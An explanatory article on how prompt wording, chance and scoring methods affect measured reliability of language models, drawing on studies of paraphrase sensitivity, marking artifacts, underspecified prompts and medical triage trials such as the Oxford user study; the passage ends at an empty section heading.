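A handful of runs measures a model's reliability less precisely than people tend to assume. A model with a 90% success rate succeeds on all five of five runs 59% of the time, so five successes can't distinguish it from a perfect model. The standard error of its measured success rate is about 13 percentage points with five runs and 3 with 100, the number the Wharton researchers used.

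Many requests have no single right answer to score. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi gave eight models the same customer feedback repeatedly and asked for the main complaints and requests. They matched the themes in each pair of answers by meaning and calculated what they call theme churn. If two answers contain $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, and $M$ of them match, the churn is

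$$1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had an average churn of 0.765 when working directly from 1,000 comments. If two answers each listed five themes, they would share only about one. Some of this difference comes from grouping the same complaints in different ways, so neither list is necessarily wrong. But a manager who asked twice would get two different sets of priorities.

Results are much steadier on other tasks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that repeated runs of a coding agent all succeeded or all failed in 81–97% of the combinations tested. The cost of the runs still varied, typically by 12–23% of the average.

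Steady answers are also no evidence of quality. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models find faults in written software requirements, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but its median score was 0.05. The newer Opus 4.7 varied far more but had a median of 0.40. A model that always refuses would also look perfectly steady, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the variation as undefined rather than zero when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

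### Separating wording from chance

Suppose people use two wordings of a request equally often, and the model succeeds on 95% of runs with one and 55% with the other. Its overall success rate is 75%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single result is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A standard rule of statistics splits this total into two parts. For $m$ equally common wordings with success rates $p_w$ and an average of $\bar{p}$,

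$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w}p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w}(p_w-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{wording}}$$

The chance part is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, which is 0.1475. The wording part is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, because each success rate lies 0.2 from the average. The two parts add up to 0.1875.

Wording therefore accounts for about 21% of the variance, even though the model fails nine times as often with the worse wording, on 45% of runs against 5%. The share of variance is low because the outcome of a single run always depends heavily on chance. Anyone who quotes a share of variance in a dispute about blame should quote the two failure rates next to it.

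More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but can't make up for untested wordings. Someone who tests only the better wording a thousand times will measure its success rate very precisely and still overestimate the overall rate by 20 points.

Too few runs cause the opposite error, making wording look more important than it is. With five runs of each wording, luck alone would sometimes push the two measured rates apart. The wording part calculated directly from those rates would average about 0.055, more than a third too high. The tester has to estimate how much of the gap luck would produce and subtract it.

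The split also depends on how often people use each wording. If only one person in ten used the worse wording, the overall success rate would rise to 91% and the wording part would fall from 0.04 to about 0.014. But those who did use it would still fail 45% of the time, and the company couldn't identify them from the smaller number.

Finally, the tester should split the variance separately for each question. In the example with five wordings and ten questions, all the wordings have the same overall success rate, so splitting the pooled results would put the wording part at zero. But on each question, four wordings succeed and one fails. If repeated runs always give the same results, the variance for each question is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, all of it from wording. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of a wording depends on the question. *The Dice Roll Method* lists interactions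 as a separate source of variation.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the results in JSON, a strict format that other software can read. They wrote one basic prompt and three rewordings, and ran each three times. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON for 98.6% of items with the basic prompt, but for only 31.2% with one of the rewordings. Chance can't explain the drop, because for 98.4% of items the three runs of the basic prompt agreed on whether the output contained any readable JSON.

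Measured prompt sensitivity depends on what counts as success. The model still chose the same category under both prompts for 94% of the items, so someone reading the answers would have noticed little change. But a company feeding them into a database would have lost most of them.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that score a robot's progress from images of it at work. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers sent the same instruction ten times, and 0.52 across different wordings of the instruction. The variance across wordings was about 33 times the variance across repeated runs, so in this case chance accounted for little of the change in scores.

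### What early studies found

The most quoted figure on prompt sensitivity comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), by Sclar, Choi and colleagues. Faghih and colleagues report that the paper found accuracy could move by as much as 76 points when only the prompt's formatting changed, such as its spacing or capital letters, and the words stayed the same. This figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show what a typical user would have experienced.

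Mizrahi and colleagues studied wording more systematically, running about 6.5 million individual tests across 20 models and 39 tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first with one version of the instructions and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, two valid versions had a negative Kendall's tau, meaning that more pairs of models ranked in opposite orders under the two versions than in the same order. The researchers also measured agreement among the rankings from all the versions at once with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and found strong agreement on only two of the 25 tasks.

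Changing a single word sometimes had a large effect. In instructions to write a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average. The same change raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same Google family, by 46 points. Users could not have chosen the better word from general prompting advice, because it depended on the model.

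Most of these models were small by today's standards, and some of the tasks were word puzzles, so both studies are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

### What studies in 2026 found

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of questions. They rewrote each question in two ways, once by swapping in synonyms and once by rearranging the sentences. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6. The researchers concluded that models rely more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

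The altered answer options make the 7.7 points hard to interpret. SQuAD, in which a model has to find the answer in a passage, is a useful comparison because the researchers left the answer unchanged. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and rearrangement by 2.7, a much smaller gap than on MMLU. This suggests that some of the loss on MMLU came from questions that had become harder or less clear. Two or three points is probably a fairer estimate of how much rewording alone lowers these models' scores.

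Kostić and colleagues also describe leaderboards as unstable, but the rankings in their own tests changed fairly little. Kendall's tau between the original and altered rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. At a tau of 0.87, about 16 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 models switched order. That matters to a buyer choosing between two close competitors, but the order is far more stable than in the tests by Mizrahi and colleagues.

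The evidence on whether larger models are steadier is mixed. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and found that the larger models were steadier and that step-by-step reasoning also helped. In tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and a set of clinical questions, but more on MMLU. The MMLU result may be partly because the smallest model got only 13% of the original questions right, so its score had little room to fall. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, asked five older models 200 opinion questions, each with five rewordings that people had checked. They attributed the differences between models more to training and reasoning design than to size, though five models are too few to settle the matter.

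Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of recent models. They tested 15 models on 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times with the original instructions and also wrote five rewordings of each. To measure robustness to wording, they divided accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1.

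The newest models generally showed modest improvements on this measure. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions changed, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline system allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On GAIA, a model that reads a question slightly differently can run an entirely different web search.

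Even these results may be too favourable, because the measure compares two averages and would give the example with ten questions and five wordings a perfect 1. The small gain in overall reliability over 24 months also needs careful reading, because the overall score combines robustness and consistency with a measure of how well a model predicts its own success. The airline tasks showed a moderate gain and GAIA almost none. Larger models were often no more consistent between runs than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

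### Models released since

Newer models look very steady on short, clear questions. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier studies exaggerated inconsistency by using ambiguous questions or forcing models to choose when they had no preference. They wrote 175 questions that either were high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, and asked every model each question 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers, separating two only if nobody could sincerely hold both.

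If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

measures how divided they are, and $e^H$ gives the equivalent number of equally common positions. The ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models, which included a version of Claude Fable, averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71–94% of the questions. So contradictions were rare in any single run, but for some models more than a quarter of these unusually clear questions produced at least one in 20 attempts.

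Graham and colleagues also asked 20 short factual questions in three ways: neutrally, with a promise of reward and with a threat. The leading models again did extremely well. Promises and threats add content to a request, so this isn't a pure test of rewording, but it suggests that such additions now rarely affect answers to simple factual questions.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) likewise found that, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models were less and less affected by the order and presentation of the options in tests of their attitude to risk, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* also found its results robust to rewording, but warned that other rewordings might still affect them.

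Answers to open-ended tasks remain less stable, as Claude Opus 4.8's changing lists of customer complaints show. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how far models depart from the familiar when they invent something, and compares six wordings of its prompt. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so the choice of wording could change which model looked most inventive. One model's average score was 5.16 with the original wording and as high as 7.97 with another.

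## Finding whether the prompt, the model or the scoring failed

Averages over thousands of test questions don't show why one particular answer was judged bad. The request may have been unclear, the model may have failed on a clear request, or the answer may have been fine and the marking wrong. These causes can also combine. Five checks help to separate them, and their order matters because testing new wordings is pointless if a marking program rejected the answer by mistake.

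| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer again by its meaning | It is right, but in an unexpected form | The scoring failed, unless someone needed that form |
| | It is still wrong | The failure is real |
| Send the identical prompt many times | Some runs succeed | Chance played a part, and the model is unreliable on this request |
| | Every run fails | The cause is steady, but could still be the wording |
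| Send other wordings, fixed in advance | Some succeed clearly more often | The model is sensitive to wording |
| | All fail | Information is missing, or the model can't do the task |
| Give the prompt to a competent person | They would have to ask for something | The prompt was underspecified |
| | They could answer it | The prompt was good enough |
| Give the different wordings to several competent people | Their answers change as much as the model's | The wordings may differ in meaning, or the case is a close call |
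| | Their answers stay the same | The model reacted to something it should have ignored |

### Scoring answers by meaning

Researchers who collect thousands of answers usually have a program mark them, and simple programs reject right answers in the wrong form. One common method for reading tests counts matching words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". If one prompt leads a model to write numbers as digits and another leads it to use words, its score changes even though both answers are right.

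Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much prompt sensitivity comes from marking of this kind. They ran four small open models, two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with open answers. Each benchmark had 12 templates, which are versions of the text around a question. They marked the answers with the usual automatic methods where these existed. They then showed Gemini 2.0 Flash each question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the reply matched.

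The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With automatic marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When a model judged the answers by their meaning, this fell to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The automatic method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted options and takes the highest, instead of checking a written answer. Pecher and colleagues found that, with bare prompts, these probabilities often lay between 0.00001 and 0.001, because the model was about to write something else. Picking the largest of several such tiny numbers is close to picking at random. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these could often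 identify the right category even when the prompt was bare. The models seemed to have the necessary information but lose it in the last steps before the output.

Better marking doesn't always need a model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.96 whether the marking was done by a model or by a program that recognises equivalent formulas. With better marking, the standard deviation for Llama-2, an older model from Meta, fell from 14 points to under 2. Some of the alarming early results on prompt sensitivity therefore probably came from the marking. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation among the four open models only rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template.

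To check the judge in the same paper, three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model's answers marked per benchmark. Correctness was identical across the templates for only 73% of the questions, ranging from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is fair for an average score. But the stable average hides a less noticed result that matters more to individual users: on the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right.

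The templates were also a mild test. They mostly changed the instructions and the option labels, for example from letters to numbers, but left the question itself alone, whereas users reword it. Newer models still change their answers on individual items even when only the instructions vary. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and each of three rewordings of the instructions changed between 11% and 16% of the labels.

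A person can judge a single disputed answer by reading it, but anyone who uses a model as the judge has to check the judge too. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that model judges give inconsistent verdicts even when the prompt is identical. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second judging prompt with the same meaning changed which of two responses the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Hua and colleagues' judge mostly agreed closely with the students, but it had the easier task of comparing a reply with a known answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes rewording the prompt that produces the answers, which tests the model, from rewording the judge's prompt, which tests the measuring instrument.

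### When the answer loses its format

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models 150 requests and five rewordings of each, at temperature zero. Some requests called for a single label or choice. When these were reworded, about 78% of the replies contained none of the permitted answers, and models often wrote conversational prose instead. For example, a model that should label a film review "positive" might write that the critic loved it. A program looking for the label would mark this wrong, but a reader would understand it. The 78% therefore measures failures to follow the required format, and the share of answers that were wrong in substance could be much lower.

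Whether a formatting failure is a scoring error depends on whether a person or a program has to read the answer. Even when a program has to read it, the prompt's wording seldom fully explains the failure. When Maiti and Chowdhury asked for output in JSON, one rewording gave readable JSON for 98% of items with Qwen2.5-7B and 28% with LLaMA-3-8B. Another gave 31% with Qwen and 96% with LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, stayed at 96% or above with every wording, so no wording was bad in itself. The test may have caused some of the failures, since it stopped every answer at 150 tokens and could have cut off longer ones before the JSON was complete.

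Companies often try to prevent such failures by telling the model to return only the answer, but this can make the answer worse. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a model that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The prompt included a sentence forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Removing it raised accuracy by about 19 points at both medical centres in the study. Because only that sentence changed, the cause is clear, which it wouldn't be if the two prompts were completely different. The lengths of the replies suggest that the ban on reasoning caused most of the loss in accuracy, but confirming this would require testing a prompt that allows reasoning and still forbids a chosen answer.

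A patient or doctor using such a system would never see that sentence. If the company told them to describe the case better, it would be looking for the fault in the wrong prompt.

### Repeating the prompt and rewording it

If the answer is still wrong after rescoring, the tester should send the identical prompt again before changing a word, because a success with a new wording might otherwise be only a lucky run. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured the effects of wording and chance by sending four models seven equivalent wordings of each question, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the wordings differed. With Qwen-3 8B on questions about common misconceptions, 17.2% of pairs from different wordings differed in correctness, compared with 6.6% of pairs from the same wording, so chance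 alone would have produced more than a third of the disagreement between wordings.

Twenty runs of each wording are usually enough to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 45%, but far too few to tell 10% from 20%. A small apparent advantage for the new wording is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

A model may be sensitive to wording even if the original prompt fails every time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from a fixed table of data. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but their lists for two similar prompts overlapped very little. Repeating only one of the prompts would not have revealed this difference. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so a small change in meaning may explain part of the difference.

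### The hindsight problem

The tester should write the other wordings down before seeing any results, because someone who keeps trying will nearly always find one that works. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of runs however the request is put. An employee who tries 20 rewordings once each has an 88% chance of at least one success:

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The employee could then show the customer a "better prompt" that is no better than the original. Sending that prompt another 20 times would expose the mistake.

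Some wordings work better than others, but that doesn't mean the user should have known which to use. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction into a robot's movements. One model succeeded in all 50 attempts with "fire up the stove" but in only 6% with "turn on the stove". The gap is far too large to be luck, yet nobody would call the second instruction a bad one.

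The same researchers searched for the best phrase for each task. In each of three rounds, a model wrote 16 rewordings and the researchers tested each one several times, using the results to guide the next round. They then retested the best phrases in new layouts, so the improvement wasn't just due to lucky selection. Ordinary users can't run such a search and usually need their first attempt to work.

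Knowing the right answer can also distort how someone rewords a prompt. Someone who knows that the participant in the experiment by Bean and colleagues had a haemorrhage will naturally write that the headache was sudden, and might even ask about bleeding, which gives the model part of the diagnosis. A correct answer to that prompt shows that the model can answer a well-informed person, but the participant was asking because they lacked that knowledge.

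A better wording should count against a user only if it beats the original on fresh runs, contains nothing the user didn't know, and is one the user could have been expected to choose before seeing the answer. Users could also keep rewording a request until the model fails and then complain about that one wording. Ideally, both sides would agree on the wordings before anyone runs them.

### What a competent reader would have lacked

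Sometimes every reasonable wording fails until someone adds a missing detail. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Prompts Don't Say* that an underspecified prompt allows several valid but inconsistent responses. In their example, the hidden instructions for a company's AI trip adviser set the task and the tone but don't mention visas, so a traveller who asks for a plan for a week in China may or may not get a reminder to check the entry rules.

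The researchers drew up 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They compared how often three models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Leaving a requirement out lowered the success rate by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were good at meeting unstated requirements about format and much worse at meeting those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather.

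A detail missing from the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the prompt caused the failure, since the model might have filled the gap or might have failed even with the detail included. Determining whether the omission caused the failure requires repeated runs with and without the detail.

Updates can also make a model worse at meeting requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements were met over 20% less often after an update, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. If a prompt that omits a requirement stops working after such an update, the omission and the update both contributed.

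Stating every requirement in the prompt does not fully solve the problem. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. These models are from 2024, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer prompt would have worked.

Yang and colleagues think that underspecification matters less to ordinary users than to companies, because a user can keep trying until one answer is satisfactory. This is true when the user can judge the result, as with a birthday poem, but a traveller who has never heard of the visa rule has no reason to ask again.

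The best test is to imagine a competent person receiving the same message. A travel agent would bring up visas without being asked, so a traveller who doesn't mention them has left out nothing the agent needs. The agent would need to know the traveller's nationality, which only the traveller can supply, but would ask for it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that earlier research on communication found underspecification to be common in human language. Even when a message is incomplete, a chatbot that neither fills the gap nor asks about it has failed where a competent adviser would not have.

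### Comparing the model with people

People's answers also depend on wording, so it would be unfair to expect a model never to change its answer when a prompt is reworded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. The paper compares this with opinion surveys, where researchers have known for decades that equivalent questions can get different answers.

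Steady answers aren't always good either. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording a set of scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average but GPT-4's by only 0.42. The rewording changed the scenarios' meaning, so the ratings should have moved, and GPT-4's moved too little.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians as the baseline for medical triage, which means deciding what care a patient needs. The cases included posts from a Reddit medical forum, messages from cancer patients and exam-style descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender. It also rewrote the posts and messages by adding emphatic words or hedges such as "maybe". Ten physicians and five models then said whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral.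 Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The study treated the majority view of the physicians who read the original as correct.

On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points after rewriting. GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Llama-3.3-70B's by 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell by only 1.3 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

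This comparison makes the physicians look less sensitive than they were, because it leaves out the cases where their majority changed. Their majority changed in 9% to 27% of the cases with a new tone, depending on the rewrite and the question. On all the Reddit posts with emphatic rewrites, the physicians lost about 5 points, GPT-4o 10 and Qwen 14. Llama also lost about 5, hardly more than the physicians.

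The physicians' own votes decided what was correct, which somewhat inflated their score on the originals, so their real loss was probably smaller than 5 points. None of the five models is a leading one today, so the study is more useful for its method than as a measure of current chatbots.

### One message, five checks

In one of the study's examples, a cancer patient writes that swallowing has been difficult and painful for a week, and asks whether the treatment is the cause or something else is wrong. The hedged version says "some difficulty" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Qwen did so for the original message but recommended neither for the hedged one. Suppose a real patient had sent the hedged version and stayed at home, and the company behind the model had replied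 that the message was too vague.

The scoring is easy to rule out as the cause of the failure, because the models had to answer yes or no and a "no" to seeing a clinician is unambiguous.

Chance is harder to rule out. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. If a model recommended a visit on half of its runs whatever the wording, its majority would switch from yes to no in a quarter of such comparisons. The low temperature makes this less likely, and chance alone seems unlikely to move four models in the same direction. But Gourabathina and colleagues chose this example from more than 200 messages because it showed a change, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Running each version twenty times would help show whether the change was due to chance.

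The researchers had fixed the rules for hedging in advance, so they hadn't searched for a phrase that would make these models fail. A tester should still try several other wordings to see whether hedging matters in general or only these particular words do. Telling patients to write confidently wouldn't solve the problem, because in a message about stomach pain, hedging moved all five models the other way, towards a test that the physicians thought unnecessary.

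The physicians who read the hedged message had no more information than the models did, and they recommended a visit. The message was therefore clear enough to decide whether the patient should be seen, although a doctor treating the patient would want to know more, such as whether they could still drink. The majority view of the three physicians was also the same for both versions, though one of them may have disagreed.

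The company's reply fails these checks, and the most likely cause of the problem is that the models were sensitive to hedging. If further runs showed that the original message failed just as often, the diagnosis would change from prompt sensitivity to general unreliability, and the patient's wording would matter even less.

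## Testing with ordinary users

GPT-4o wrote the hedged message about painful swallowing, so the experiment shows how models react to that wording but not whether a patient would ever use it. Many tests have this weakness because testers write the prompts themselves, take them from exams or have a model produce them. Abinitha Gourabathina, the experiment's lead author, told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, but people use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

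In the operational profile's notation, these tests measure the failure rate $f(x)$ for requests the testers chose. Estimating $P(x)$, the share of people who ask in each way, requires messages from ordinary users.

### How experts and ordinary people ask

Doctors who write a test case know which symptoms matter and include them. Models may also answer them differently because they sound like doctors. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases, written as if by the patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Many models gave the clinician something like a colleague's opinion and the others simpler, more hedged advice. Some simplification is sensible, but a doctor who tests a chatbot by typing as a doctor may never see the answers that patients get.

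Prompts written by experts can also make a product look worse than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload their medical records. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American family doctors' association AAFP, reports that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians and found significant limitations in how it directed acutely ill patients to care. According to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use, in which people ask follow-up questions and add context. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to good scores on cases written by experts. Only a test with users can show whether they do ask follow-up questions.

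Research on how untrained people write prompts goes back at least to *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), in which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants mostly tried ideas as they thought of them, often judged an approach by a single success or failure, and expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. However, they were doing a deployer's job, and models have since become much easier to instruct.

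Vague questions are still common. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that coaches people to ask an AI specific questions while they solve a problem. Without coaching, 40.5% of first drafts of questions were specific in the first task and 33.9% in the second. With coaching, 57.3% and 65.4% were specific, even before the tool commented on the draft. When 30 of the 40 participants came back a week later, the coached group's lead had shrunk to 43.7% against 32.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

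### How to design a user test

A user test gives people a goal and leaves the wording to them. It needs five steps:

1. Have experts write the scenarios and agree on the right answers before anyone takes part.
2. Recruit people who resemble the expected users in age, education, language and experience.
3. Assign them at random to use the model or to do without it.
4. Record every message and reply, and what each participant finally decides.
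5. Give the model the complete scenarios without a participant.

Random assignment keeps enthusiastic AI users from clustering in one group. Comparing participants who used the model with the model working alone shows how much performance drops when a person does the asking, and comparing them with the group that had no model shows whether the product helps. Testers can also rerun the recorded messages, both unchanged and reworded, to separate chance from prompt sensitivity.

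### The Oxford trial

The two headache messages come from a randomised trial of this kind by Bean and colleagues. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, collected the data between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on which of five levels of care each patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention.

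The 1,298 participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

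| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

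Across all four groups, participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group on this measure, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". The results support this for naming conditions, but show only that the chatbots didn't help with choosing care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

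### Where the right answers got lost

The figures for naming conditions show roughly where the failures occurred. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants asked the questions, the models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 points. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then named one, a further drop of at least 34 points. Prompt sensitivity can explain only part of the first drop, because missing information and the models' other mistakes also contributed to it.

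To find out what went wrong, the researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused too narrowly on a single term that was not central to the scenario, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other. One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a participant in Britain.

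Bean and colleagues do not count how often the models gave inconsistent answers to similar messages, so their trial can't show how common prompt sensitivity was. Their main example is the pair of headache messages, and one of those left out the sudden onset. The trial does show that missing information was common.

The larger loss came after the models had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were on the list, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. Most of the suggestions were not on the list and participants had little way of knowing which ones were, so it would be harsh to say they ignored good advice. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some coped better, and when Llama 3 misread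 the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right answer.

Better communication would have improved the choice of care only so far, because the models alone got it right just 56.3% of the time.

The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. They could borrow words from a written description, whereas real patients must find their own words for their pain. The participants were not frightened, and fear might have changed what they wrote. The researchers connected to the models directly rather than through the companies' own apps, whose hidden instructions could have changed the answers.

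### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores had little relation to how well people did with them. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of participants using them succeeded.

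The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to use everyday language. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for human participants. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care in all ten runs or in none.

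The simulation didn't even reliably predict which scenarios people would find difficult. On a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores, a slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care and indistinguishable from zero for naming conditions. A newer model might imitate patients better, but checking this would require testing real people again.

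In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior researcher, compares user testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is apt for a chatbot that advises patients, though testing that strict would be excessive for one that suggests recipes.

### Newer models

No randomised trial appears to have repeated the experiment on the general public with models released in 2025 or 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people would get better results with them. Xiao and colleagues tested three chatbots, including GPT-5.5, on respiratory questions without involving human users. Many answers were accurate and safe, but all three chatbots sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, particularly in acute cases.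 The researchers concluded that their results do not establish that unsupervised use is safe.

Two studies with real patients are more encouraging. In one, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 people at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set beforehand, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

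The other study, by Cotte and colleagues, examined how patients' plans and actual care changed after they used an AI platform for assessing symptoms. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* that patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Taking a history and assessing symptoms both usually involve asking the patient questions, which may help people who don't know what to mention. But neither study compared its system with an ordinary chatbot, so this explanation is untested.

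### Typos, tone and spacing

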